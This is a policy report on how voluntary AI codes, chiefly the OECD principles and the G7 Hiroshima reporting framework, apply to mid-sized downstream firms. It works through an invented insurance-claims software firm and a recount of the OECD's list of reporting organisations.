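# Voluntary AI principles in mid-sized firms: how they spread and whether they change practice

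## The voluntary AI codes and the mid-sized firms they now address

A voluntary AI code is a public statement of how organisations should build or use artificial intelligence (AI), and they can ignore it without breaking any law. Two of the best known come from groups of governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, issued its AI Principles in 2019. The Group of Seven (G7) large democracies followed in 2023 with a code of conduct, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 wrote that code for the makers of the most advanced systems, but governments have since turned to companies that are far from building such systems. In May 2026 the OECD relaunched the questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the Hiroshima code, and in its announcement the OECD (2026) particularly emphasised including small and medium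 enterprises.

Mid-sized firms are hard to judge from outside. Researchers and journalists closely study what the leading AI laboratories publish, but few outsiders will ever read a regional insurer's AI policy. A government can count such a firm among a code's adopters without knowing whether the code has changed how anyone there works.

### Downstream firms and their size

Most mid-sized firms get their AI from another company. A haulage company with 120 employees buys software that sorts job applicants' résumés. A software house with 300 employees licenses a language model from a large laboratory and uses it to build a customer-service assistant that it sells to retailers. An engineering consultancy with 700 employees adapts a freely downloadable model so that its staff can search old project files. All three are downstream firms, meaning that they use, adapt or build products on models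 developed elsewhere.

Official vocabulary is less settled. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) limits "downstream" to enterprises that use AI systems in their own operations, products and services. It groups companies that modify and redeploy a model with the developers, so the haulier would count as downstream and the software house probably would not. Most codes use a simpler distinction between a developer, which makes an AI model or application, and a deployer, which uses one in its own work or service. The Australian Government's *Introduction to the standard* defines a deployer as anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. Canadian officials use "manager" for much the same role, and the Government of Canada's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* gives résumé sorting as an example. One firm can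 be both developer and deployer, as the software house is.

A mid-sized firm here has roughly 50 to 1,000 employees, a range that official statistics split at 250. The OECD classes firms with fewer than 10 employees as micro, 10 to 49 as small, 50 to 249 as medium-sized, and 250 or more as large. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first Hiroshima reports, sorted the reporting organisations into these classes. On that scale the haulier is medium-sized, while the software house and the consultancy are large, as is Microsoft. Figures for "small and medium enterprises" therefore leave out mid-sized firms with 250 or more employees and combine the rest with start-ups of three people.

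The OECD expects even smaller firms to carry out due diligence, which means looking for harms they may cause or contribute to and acting on them. It expects the effort to be in proportion to the firm's size and the severity of the harm, and it encourages smaller firms to share the cost through industry initiatives.

### The OECD AI Principles

Ministers adopted the principles in May 2019 as part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). There are five:

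- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five further recommendations concern national policy and are for governments alone.

The OECD principles are broadly worded but set some specific expectations. Under the transparency principle, an organisation should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, including at work, and should give anyone harmed by its output enough information to challenge that output. Under the accountability principle, it should manage risk systematically at every phase of a system's life, according to its role and its ability to act. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023, partly to make clear that it covers systems that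 generate content, and revised the principles in May 2024. The additions included a call for organisations to co-operate on risk with their suppliers and users, which is directly relevant to downstream firms because they often control little of the system they depend on.

An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment by the governments that adhere to it, 47 by the OECD's count, and has no legal force. The Council also calls on all "AI actors" to put the principles into practice. The term covers any organisation that deploys or operates AI, including the haulier, but companies cannot sign the Recommendation. A company can adopt the principles only by citing them in a policy of its own, which takes one line on a website, or by following guidance that draws on them, such as the due diligence guidance or the Hiroshima code. A firm that follows such guidance may be acting on the OECD principles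 without having heard of them.

### The Hiroshima Process

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October they welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations developing advanced AI systems. Digital ministers completed a wider package in December. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, it contained the code, guiding principles for everyone in the AI supply chain, an OECD report on generative AI and a programme of joint projects.

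The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers voluntary guidance, in 11 actions, to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including generative systems and foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extends the 11 headline principles to deployers "when and as relevant and appropriate", and states that some elements are possible only for developers. It adds a twelfth principle, on improving digital literacy and sharing information about emerging risks. Read strictly, the principles therefore cover a downstream firm that builds no advanced system of its own, but the code does not.

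In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to working with the OECD on ways to monitor the code. The OECD opened the resulting reporting framework, a questionnaire, in February 2025. Its original version had 39 questions in seven sections, from risk identification to research on safety. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate and renew their reports each year. The OECD checks that each report is complete, but not that it is accurate, and publishes it in full.

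Both developers and deployers may report. The framework is nominally about advanced AI, but according to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines an advanced system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This is close to the OECD's definition of any AI system, and the haulier's résumé software would qualify as advanced. Some of the first to report still found that the framework fit them awkwardly, and marked several questions as not applicable.

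The revised version is meant to fix this. According to the OECD (2026), it separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Much of the framework's appeal to smaller companies is that it is easy to join. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for firms preparing a report, describes the process as within reach of companies with limited resources and points out that it does not require the kind of audit that international standards do. Without that audit, however, a report is weaker evidence about the firm that filed it.

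### Other instruments on offer

A mid-sized firm that wants to commit itself publicly to responsible AI has several alternatives.

| Instrument | Issuer | Addressee | How a firm adopts it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | By using it | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | By running the management system it specifies | Independent auditor, if the firm seeks a certificate |
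| Voluntary AI Safety Standard (2024) | Australian Government | All organisations in the supply chain, chiefly deployers | By following 10 guardrails | None |
| Guidance for AI Adoption (2025) | Australia's National AI Centre | Deployers and developers | By following 6 practices | None |
| Code of conduct on generative AI (2023) | Government of Canada | Developers and managers of advanced generative systems | By signing | None on signatories in general |
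| AI Pact (pledges since 2024) | European Commission | Providers and deployers of any size | By signing pledges | None; the Commission invites progress reports |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | By signing | The Commission's AI Office monitors adherence |

Only ISO/IEC 42001 lets a typical downstream firm have an outsider examine its practice. It is a management standard, so the auditor checks how the firm assigns responsibility for AI and reviews its risks, but does not certify individual products. NIST's framework covers similar topics, but firms apply it themselves. The Australian Government drew on both to write its own standard, and the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) later condensed that standard's 10 guardrails into six practices.

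Where firms can sign a voluntary instrument, signing may commit them to a lot or a little. Signatories to the Canadian code commit to the measures that match their role. Of the 18 measures in the table that the Government of Canada (2023) published with the code, five apply to managers of any system in scope, and a sixth, on cyber-security, applies when the system is widely available to the public. The rest are for developers. Simple tools such as grammar checkers are out of scope, according to the Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*. Companies that join the EU's AI Pact make at least three legally non-binding pledges to the European Commission: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to map the systems that the EU's AI Act is likely to class as high-risk, and to work to raise AI literacy among staff.

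Providers have stronger reasons to sign the general-purpose code. Those that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those that do not should expect more requests for information. The haulier cannot sign it, and the software house can sign only if it provides a general-purpose model of its own.

Several of these codes were meant to precede legislation, which has not always followed. The Canadian government intended its code to apply until a planned AI and Data Act took effect, but that bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* recounts. Australian officials aligned the first nine of their guardrails with mandatory ones that the government was considering. In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, the law firm White & Case interprets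 the 2025 guidance as casting doubt on whether the mandatory guardrails will be introduced. The AI Pact, by contrast, prepares companies for a law that has already been enacted. A firm that joins may simply be getting ready for duties it will soon have anyway, so it is hard to credit the Pact with what the firm does next.

### Decoupling

A firm can adopt any of these instruments without changing how it works. Sociologists call this decoupling and trace the idea to John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), who argued that organisations adopt formal policies to meet outside expectations while shielding their daily work from them. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of the research since, describes a kind of buffer in which management responds to pressure from legislation, public policy or activists by adopting a policy,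 but leaves the underlying routines unchanged. Symbolic adoption means adopting a policy mainly for appearance's sake, with little or no change in practice.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished this gap between policy and practice from the gap between practice and intended result. In the second case, an organisation does what it committed to do, but the intended benefit does not follow. Jabbouri and colleagues cite the British police, who introduced part-time working and ended up with only slightly more part-time posts.

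Both gaps already have counterparts in AI. The counterpart to the gap between policy and practice comes from the 2025 Responsible AI Index, an Australian survey. According to the law firm Maddocks, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had implemented responsible practices. The comparison is loose, because agreeing with a survey statement commits a firm to less than signing a code does.

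The first Hiroshima reports illustrate a gap between practice and result. The framework was meant partly to let outsiders compare how organisations handle risk. The organisations kept their promises and reported, but Bogen and colleagues found that submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined that with accounts of particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so comparison was difficult. The OECD has since given the questionnaire a tighter structure. If later reports prove comparable, the gap will have been an early problem rather than decoupling, which means a lasting gap.

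Jabbouri and colleagues think modern organisations are less likely than before to adopt policies without putting them into practice, because monitoring and audit push them to implement what they adopt. They think failures now tend to occur when organisations implement practices that do not achieve the intended results. This argument depends on monitoring, and most voluntary AI codes have very little, so there is no strong reason to think the gap between policy and practice has narrowed among the firms that adopt them.

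### The questions in order

Any assessment of whether a firm has really adopted a code has to start with what the firm promised. A company that mentions the OECD principles on its website has promised much less than one that signs the Canadian code as a manager, so it makes no sense to judge the first company by the Canadian code's commitments.

What a commitment covers also depends on who made it. A deployer's commitment covers different work from a developer's, and a parent company's may or may not extend to the subsidiary where people use the system.

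How the code reached the firm also matters, because a customer who writes a guardrail into a contract gives a supplier a reason to act that a government webinar does not.

It is worth asking what the firm does in practice only after that, and the answer can't rest on the firm's published statement, because that is the claim being tested. An evaluator then needs to compare the firm's practice with its earlier record or with similar firms that never joined, since a careful firm may have had the same habits for years before it signed anything.

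## What a mid-sized firm takes on when it adopts the Hiroshima code

A company adopts the Hiroshima code publicly by filing a report on how it follows the code's 11 actions. A firm that rents its model has to work out which actions it can take itself and which only its supplier can take, and some of the code will not apply to it.

The claims firm is an invented company with 180 employees. It sells insurers an assistant that reads the documents in a claim, summarises them and suggests whether to pay. The assistant runs on a language model that the firm rents from a large AI laboratory. The firm wrote the model's instructions, connected it to the insurers' records and designed the screens, but it did not train the model and cannot look inside it. The insurers' claims handlers use the assistant and decide each claim.

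### The 11 actions

The G7 calls on organisations to follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", which lets a firm do less where little can go wrong. The claims firm can't rely much on that allowance, because a bad suggestion from its software could cost a claimant the money to repair a house, whatever the firm's size. For this firm, the actions divide roughly as follows.

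| Action | Who can carry it out | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | The firm for the assistant; the laboratory for the model | A dated risk assessment that covers wrongful refusals; test results on past claims; the name of whoever approved release |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | The firm, with help from insurers | A log of faults, with the dates when staff found and fixed them |
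| 3. Publish capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | The firm, drawing on the laboratory's documents | A public product description that lists claims the assistant should not handle |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | The firm | Copies of notices to insurers and to the laboratory |
| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk policies | The firm | A policy with a named owner and a review date; training records |
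| 6. Invest in security | The firm for its software and claim files; the laboratory for the model's weights (its learned parameters) | An outside tester's report on a simulated attack; access records; the supplier's contract terms |
| 7. Make AI-generated content identifiable | The laboratory for watermarks; the firm for visible labels | The label as users see it on screen and in letters |
| 8. Prioritise safety research | Mostly irrelevant | A stated reason for leaving it out |
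| 9. Use AI on the world's greatest challenges | Mostly irrelevant, apart from teaching users about AI | Training material for claims handlers |
| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | The firm, as a user of standards | A certificate, or a written comparison of its practice with a standard |
| 11. Manage data quality; protect personal data and intellectual property | The firm for claim files; the laboratory for training data | A data-protection assessment; contract terms on whether the laboratory may keep claim files or train on them |

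The risks the G7 lists under action 1 include help with making biological weapons, models that copy themselves, discrimination and loss of privacy. Only the laboratory can test its model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, so the claims firm can do little more than read the published results and choose its supplier accordingly. The firm is better placed than the laboratory to test for discrimination. Whether the assistant suggests refusing more claims from people who write in a second language depends on the insurers' files and on the firm's own instructions to the model, and the laboratory tests neither. If the firm does not look for the problem, probably nobody will until claimants complain. It also has to test again whenever the laboratory replaces the rented model with a newer one, because the old results may no longer hold.

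The G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that a business with a higher-risk use buy from a trusted supplier that has already tested its system. Its example of monitoring after release is a customer-service chatbot. The business should watch the chatbot's responses, and may need the developer's help to fix it if it keeps giving wrong information or users can turn it to other purposes. In the claims firm's case, insurers will come to it as the developer, and it will go to the laboratory when the fault lies in the model.

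The toolkit grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants frequently named principles 1, 2 and 10 as the hardest for smaller firms to apply. The G7's guiding principles and the code's actions have the same numbers and headings. The workshop and a follow-up survey drew more than 260 people, including officials and academics, so the finding reflects impressions rather than a measure of how firms are doing. It is still bad news for the claims firm, which cannot hand principles 1 and 2 to anyone else. For principle 10, the toolkit lists a Canadian standard, CAN/DGSI 101:2025, meant for organisations with fewer than 500 employees.

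The claims firm is responsible for incident reporting because it sits between the laboratory and the insurers. An insurer's claims handler who notices that the assistant misreads water-damage reports will tell the claims firm, if anyone. Only the claims firm knows which other insurers have the same version, and only it can report the fault to the laboratory. It depends on the insurers as much as on the laboratory, since it may never learn of an error that an insurer corrects without reporting it.

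Much of the firm's evidence on security and data protection is in its contract with the laboratory. Claim files contain medical and bank account details, and the firm continually sends them to the laboratory's servers. It can choose what to send and may be able to choose how long the laboratory keeps the data, but a customer of this size will probably have to accept the laboratory's standard terms on most other matters. Bogen and colleagues found that firms in narrow market segments often know little about what their suppliers do, which makes questions on data quality and risk mitigation hard to answer. The claims firm can show that it read the terms and chose the strictest settings on offer, but it cannot vouch for how the laboratory handles the data.

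An evaluator should not mark down a firm like this one for having little to report on research, because the G7 was thinking of model developers when it asked for investment in mitigation tools and work on the climate crisis. The firm can still carry out parts of these actions. Action 7 also encourages labels that tell people they are dealing with an AI system, and action 9 includes teaching workers what such systems can and can't do. Both cost the claims firm little and are useful to a claims handler with 80 files to get through in a day.

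### The questionnaire and version 2.0

Every organisation filled in the same original questionnaire, answering nearly all of its 39 questions in free text, so a company that rented its model had to respond to questions about guarding unreleased model weights. Ema and colleagues pointed out that several questions in different sections asked for similar information. Bogen and colleagues criticised the wording of many questions, which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and elicited little detail about how the organisation did it.

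The reporting framework's questions do not match the code's actions one to one. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications shows how they correspond in a guide for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). To learn how a company handles misuse after release (action 2), a reader has to read both the security and governance sections. Technical standards come up in five of the seven sections.

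Version 2.0, the May 2026 revision, keeps the seven sections but changes most of their content. An organisation now starts by ticking its role or roles (model developer, application developer, deployer). Microsoft staff had proposed this division six months earlier in a contribution to the Tokyo handbook. Most questions now start with tick boxes, followed by space for explanation. The OECD (2026) refined the form in a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It also added questions on AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence, and links to a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that a company can cite a tool by name.

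The claims firm is an application developer under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, because it builds a service on someone else's model and supplies it to others. Its insurers are deployers. The G7 toolkit would probably class the claims firm as a deployer too, because it defines a developer as a company that trains the system. The OECD questionnaire recommends which roles should answer each question.

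| Section | Related actions | Questions for an application developer | Questions for a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
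| 6. Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 30 | 22 |

The claims firm can skip only one of the 31 numbered questions, the one on the sources of training data. Many of the others have several parts. Sorting the questions by role helps an insurer far more than it helps a small company that builds applications, and any time the claims firm saves will come mainly from ticking boxes instead of writing long answers. In an optional item, organisations can estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance. If enough of them fill it in, outsiders will have a better idea of how much time and money reporting takes for a company of this size.

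Some of the questions for deployers are short. An insurer with a decent complaints department could answer numbers 22 and 23 in an afternoon. Number 22 is "Are relevant staff trained on your organization's governance policies and risk management practices?" and number 23 is "Are steps taken to address reported incidents documented and maintained internally?" The possible answers to both are yes, no and not applicable, and an organisation that answers yes must then describe what it does.

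Question 13 is weaker. It covers what an organisation does after release to "monitor and respond to vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse", which is the most important part of the code for the claims firm. The form offers four boxes, one of them "Conduct post-deployment monitoring", and no follow-up requires a description. A company that employs two people to check the assistant's work every week could tick the same box as one that glances at it once a quarter. The difference would show only if they explained it elsewhere, for instance under question 7, where they must describe their approach to risk across the system's whole life.

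Question 3, on whether an organisation can receive and pass on incident reports, has a different kind of gap. The OECD recommends it to both kinds of developer but not to deployers, even though the insurers' claims handlers are the people most likely to see the assistant fail.

The new form treats a firm's dependence on its providers more realistically than the old one did. In four parts of the question on cyber-security, a company can tick a box to say it has delegated the duties by contract to its model or infrastructure provider. For the claims firm, that answer is accurate for model weights but would be a poor one for insider threats, because its own staff can open the claim files. The form has no such box under data quality or privacy, where the firm depends on the laboratory just as much, so the firm will have to explain the arrangement in its own words.

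Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter framework for organisations that struggle with some of the questions, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations in the main one. The OECD instead simplified the form that everyone uses. Tick-boxes should make the claims firm's report easier to compare with Microsoft's, but they also make it easier for either company to reveal very little.

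### Preparing a report

The Tokyo handbook by Ema and colleagues explains how a company can do the work in six steps. They wrote it for the first questionnaire, but the steps don't depend on the old wording.

1. Appoint a coordinator or a small team that can deal with both managers and technical staff.
2. Collect the documents that already exist, and decide what the report will cover.
3. For each question, find out what is missing, which department knows the answer and who has to approve it.
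4. Bring the departments together to agree on the text, and get it approved.
5. Submit the report through the OECD's website.
6. Update it every year, ideally in the same month, and point out what has improved.

At the claims firm the coordinator might be the compliance manager, with a day a week to spare. Step 2 takes the most thought. Ema and colleagues advise a company to decide in what capacity it is reporting, who the report is for, and whether it describes a model, a service or the whole organisation. The claims firm would do best to report on the service, as an application developer, for the insurers' purchasing departments. It could add company-wide answers on security and training if it labelled them that way. A report that mixes these levels without saying so can suggest that the firm tests every product as carefully as the one it tests best.

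The handbook also divides the building of AI governance into seven phases, each with its own purpose and responsible departments, so that a company can see how far it has got. It advises companies preparing a Hiroshima report to assume that phase 4 or 5 is already in place. The claims firm should therefore have a good part of its governance working before it starts its report. The report would then mostly record habits the firm had already formed, and an evaluator should be slow to credit the code with them. This advice conflicts slightly with the handbook's encouragement elsewhere that even a small start is valuable, and some companies will surely act on that encouragement and report early.

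The handbook includes a worksheet with sample answers to each question, which Ema and colleagues generalised from reports that companies filed in April 2025. Each question has a common example that could apply to many companies and a more detailed one. The samples help a compliance manager who has never seen such a form, and Ema and colleagues tell users to adapt them to their own situation. A hurried manager, however, could paste in the common examples and still have a presentable report. Using the worksheet well takes some background, and Ema and colleagues expect readers to know about as much as someone with the Japan Deep Learning Association's general certificate, which covers basic AI concepts, their social effects and their risks in business.

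In the handbook, Koichi Takagi of KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, describes how staff used a generative AI model to draft answers to the questions from the company's public documents, which took seconds. Staff then checked the drafts, made the final judgements themselves, consulted colleagues across the company and obtained executive approval. Because the model used only published material, the company avoided most worries about leaking confidential information.

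Drafting with a model from public documents takes little work, but it suits KDDI better than the claims firm. KDDI is a large telecommunications company with years of published policies for a model to draw on. The claims firm has a privacy notice and some marketing pages, and a model working from those would produce more marketing. A draft based on public documents also can't include anything the company hasn't already published. Any new information has to come from the manual check, when someone asks the people who do the work.

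A report can be specific without taking much work. In its 2025 report, KDDI answered the question on testing by explaining that internal auditors interview teams about planned AI systems, using the teams' responses to a checklist, and that an advisory board of outside experts meets when needed. It linked to the board's public page. A reader learns who does what and at which stage. Without this detail, a reader could not see that the answer covers interviews and advice, when the question was about tests of the system itself.

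### How answers go wrong

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025, most of them from large companies. They also surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. They judged quality from the text of the reports, so their findings reflect how companies described their practice, which may be better or worse than described.

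The most damaging fault was that most organisations described their governance without clearly separating what they already did from what they were planning or piloting. A sentence such as "we assess all systems for bias" could describe current practice or a future plan. Companies also described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results that would let a reader judge the quality of the tests. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which the company can change or delete later.

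Many smaller developers wrote in detail about testing, where they were technically strong, but had little to report on who was in charge. Some cited a long list of standards to look more mature than their size would suggest, and others mixed real content with promotion. A report on an OECD website is free publicity, so the claims firm's sales director will want to see the draft.

TELUS Digital's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how answering "not applicable" can leave out information that readers need. Asked whether it shares information about incidents involving advanced AI, the Canadian digital-services company replied: "Not applicable, as TELUS Digital does not deploy Advanced AI systems." It began its answer on labelling AI-generated content the same way, but added that its product Fuel iX is clearly labelled as an AI system. Readers of the first answer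 therefore don't learn what the company does when that product fails.

TELUS Digital's reading has some merit, since a company may reasonably think that its product is not among the most advanced systems. The OECD's wider definition, however, would cover Fuel iX. The claims firm faces the same ambiguity, and its safest course is to give a reason with every "not applicable" and use the phrase only for things it does not do. A question about protecting model weights does not apply because the firm stores none, but it has users, so it cannot skip the question of what they are told.

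Other answers in the same report are long without being informative. When asked whether it publishes documents about the capabilities and limits of its AI, TELUS Digital listed security measures such as encryption and quarterly vulnerability checks but did not answer yes or no. Elsewhere it wrote that it "appears to have" a comprehensive approach to risk, and that its privacy principles "likely" extend to AI development. The wording reads as if someone had inferred the practice from policy documents without asking the team responsible. KDDI's method carries the same risk if the check by hand is careless. The clearest answers are among the shortest, such as TELUS Digital's reply of "Not at the moment" to the question of whether it works with community groups on AI for global challenges.

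Ema and colleagues advise companies to do the same more systematically, by marking each measure as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented, adding a brief plan for whatever is missing, and never leaving a blank. They argue that readers take an admitted gap as a sign of honesty. That may be true of researchers, but an insurer's purchasing department is less certain to see it that way, and a firm that expects to lose a contract by admitting a gap will be tempted to avoid mentioning it.

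Bogen and colleagues also say that a good answer on risk would explain how the organisation decides which risks come first and name the harms it has in mind, including everyday ones. It would set out who can stop a release, at which points in a product's life someone has to approve it, and what the board oversees. They also want to know whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure. A company of 180 people may have no safety team, but the concern still applies. At the claims firm, the person who approves a new version should not be the one whose bonus depends on delivering it by the end of the month.

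### Rewriting a vague answer

Question 2B in the new form is about how an organisation uses incident reports after release to spot emerging issues and trigger corrective action. Suppose the claims firm's first draft, also invented, reads like this:

> We take incidents seriously. We use our processes to identify emerging issues promptly, and we keep improving our approach to responsible AI.

Nothing in it could turn out to be false. A version that someone could check might read:

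> Since March 2026, insurers have reported faults through a form inside the assistant, and two claims specialists have compared 200 randomly chosen summaries a week with the original files. From July to September 2026 they checked 2,600 summaries and found 39 with an error that could have changed a payment. We told the insurer within two working days in 36 of those cases. The head of claims quality can switch off payment suggestions for any type of claim, and did so for water damage from 4 to 19 August. We do not yet compare error rates for claims written in a second language, but plan to start in February 2027.

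The second version is hard to write without having done the work, because the figures have to come from a log. Outsiders can also check it. Every customer knows whether the payment suggestions for water damage disappeared in August, and the insurers concerned know whether they received a notice. Readers can compare next year's report with this one on the 1.5% error rate and the promise for February. The firm could still have made the numbers up, but it would then have told a specific lie that its customers could catch, which is a much bigger risk than calling its processes robust.

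Every report is public, so the OECD warns organisations to leave out confidential information. The claims firm's sales director will also object that no competitor has published an error rate. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies may resist comparable reporting because it could expose gaps between them and their peers. The claims firm could publish the method and the dates, and give the error figures to insurers under contract. Its customers could then check the whole answer, while everyone else could check only the published part.

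## Counting the firms that have adopted

When the claims firm files its report, it gets a row in a public table on the OECD's website, listing its name, country, reporting quarter and publication date. A ministry checking how far the Hiroshima code has spread will probably start with this table, as will an insurer checking a supplier's sales pitch.

Each row is backed by a written document, which most voluntary codes can't offer, but nobody is required to check it. The OECD now also offers recognition under a "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process). It warns that this neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

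### A recount of the OECD list

On 30 November 2026 the list held 60 reports. The totals below come from counting its rows and are not OECD statistics. Anyone can repeat the count later.

There are 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They come from 44 organisations, but exact name matching would give 48 because some names changed slightly. OpenAI became "OpenAI Opco, LLC" in its second year, and the names of Anthropic, Infosys and Hitachi changed by a suffix or a full stop. Two American rows, one from each year, have no name and are almost certainly Google's. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil-society group, lists Google among the first reporters on its tracking page, *Hiroshima AI Process*.

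| When the organisation reported | Organisations | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 16 | 32 |
| 2025 only | 9 | 9 |
| 2026 only | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 44 | 60 |

The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and its affiliate TELUS Digital count as two organisations here because each filed its own report in 2025. Counting each corporate group only once would give a total of 43.

The recount agrees with earlier published figures, which differ because they were taken on different dates. The list had 19 reports in early May 2025 and 20 when Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) wrote the OECD's own analysis of it, *How are AI developers managing risks?* Bogen and colleagues counted 24 in late November. CAIDP counted 25 on 4 May 2026, so the list had not grown in the first four months of that year.

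Readers cannot tell from the publication dates which firms reported promptly. Of the 35 reports from 2026, 31 are dated 2 October, although 16 of those belong to the second quarter and 15 to the third. The OECD may have published them in one batch, or the date may record a change to its website.

### Renewals and pledges

Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations, or 64%, have filed the yearly update that the OECD asks for. It is fairer to leave out the five that first reported in October 2025 or later, because their second report only just became due or is not due yet. Of the 20 that reported by the end of May 2025, 14 have filed an update. The other six are SoftBank, TELUS Digital, the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, ai21 of Israel, KYP.ai of Germany and West Lake, an American research and education service.

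A renewal rate of 70% is respectable for a voluntary exercise, particularly as most of the 14 probably had to start again on a new form. Renewal suggests that someone at the organisation is still responsible for reporting. It is not evidence that practice improved between the two reports, and the change of questionnaire makes improvement harder to judge. The nine organisations that have not renewed stay on the list because their 2025 reports remain online, whereas the UN Global Compact expels companies that stop reporting. A ministry that quotes 44 adopters is therefore including some that may have lost interest.

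Follow-through on pledges has been worse. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete a report. It published the names and encouraged organisations to report by 1 September, in time for its next analytical review. The table names 55 organisations, including non-companies such as a Korean school and the CEA, a French public research body. By 30 November, 20 of the 55 (36%) had a 2026 report on the list. One cell in the table is blank. If it is Google's, as the alphabetical order suggests, the count is 21 of 56.

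Firms that had reported before were much more likely to report than those that had not. Fifteen of the 55 had already reported in 2025, and ten of them did so again. Of the 40 that had never reported, only ten followed through with a report.

Some of the missing reports may still arrive, because the OECD accepts them at any time and may publish them in batches. But none of the four reports published since 2 October came from an organisation on the pledge list. A shortage of staff can't explain every absence, because the organisations yet to report include large companies such as Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Zalando.

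The pledge list also did not reliably predict which firms would report. Nine of the 19 newcomers were not on it, and neither were Anthropic, Hitachi or NTT, which all renewed. A forecast of the autumn's reports made from the list in June would have been too high.

Company announcements can blur the difference between joining a reporting framework and publishing a report under it. OpenText (2026), a Canadian software company, announced on 29 May that it had "joined" the framework. Its report belongs to the second quarter, so it may well have filed within weeks, but the report was not published until 2 October. A customer who read the press release that summer could have thought a report was already available.

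Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework, Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half had reported. They think stronger incentives would help, for example if governments and large deployers gave weight to reports when choosing suppliers.

### Which organisations report

Japan (11), France (10), the United States (9) and Canada (5) account for 35 of the 44 organisations. The other nine come from seven countries. None are from Britain or Italy, although both belong to the G7, which wrote the code.

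No French organisations reported in 2025. Ten did in 2026, the year France held the G7 presidency and hosted the relaunch. Without them, the list would have gained 25 reports in 2026, the same number as in 2025. Nearly all the apparent growth in the yearly total therefore came from France, and whether it lasts will be clear only when those ten are due to renew. The country column is also slightly unreliable, as Criteo, an advertising company founded in Paris, appears under Luxembourg.

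The OECD does not publish the size of the organisations on its list. Bogen and colleagues worked out the sizes of the first 24 and found 18 large organisations, three medium-sized, three micro and none with 10 to 49 employees. Some of the 18 may still be mid-sized under this report's limit of 1,000 employees.

The 19 newcomers are harder to classify by size. OpenText, Criteo and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, are large, but the headcounts of firms such as SUHUL LLC and By My Side Labs are not clear from the list. A generous assumption is that the other 16 newcomers all have fewer than 250 employees. Even then, adding the three large newcomers and Infosys, which reported too late for Bogen and colleagues to include, brings the number of large organisations to 22 of the 44. So at least half of the organisations on a list that the OECD now promotes to small and medium enterprises are large.

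Some of the smaller participants are also unusual. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, has reported twice, and according to Bogen and colleagues it used its first report to outline how it advises clients. EuroAIGuard Conseil, a French newcomer, has the word for consultancy in its name. Fayston Preparatory School in Korea has also reported twice. These are legitimate participants, and a school's account of how it handles AI may be more useful to other schools than a report from Microsoft. But a consultancy that advises on AI governance has a commercial reason to be on the list, which the haulage company lacks. If an official counts the consultancy as a small firm that has adopted the code, the figure for small firms rises without any more ordinary small businesses adopting it.

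### The firms that could have reported

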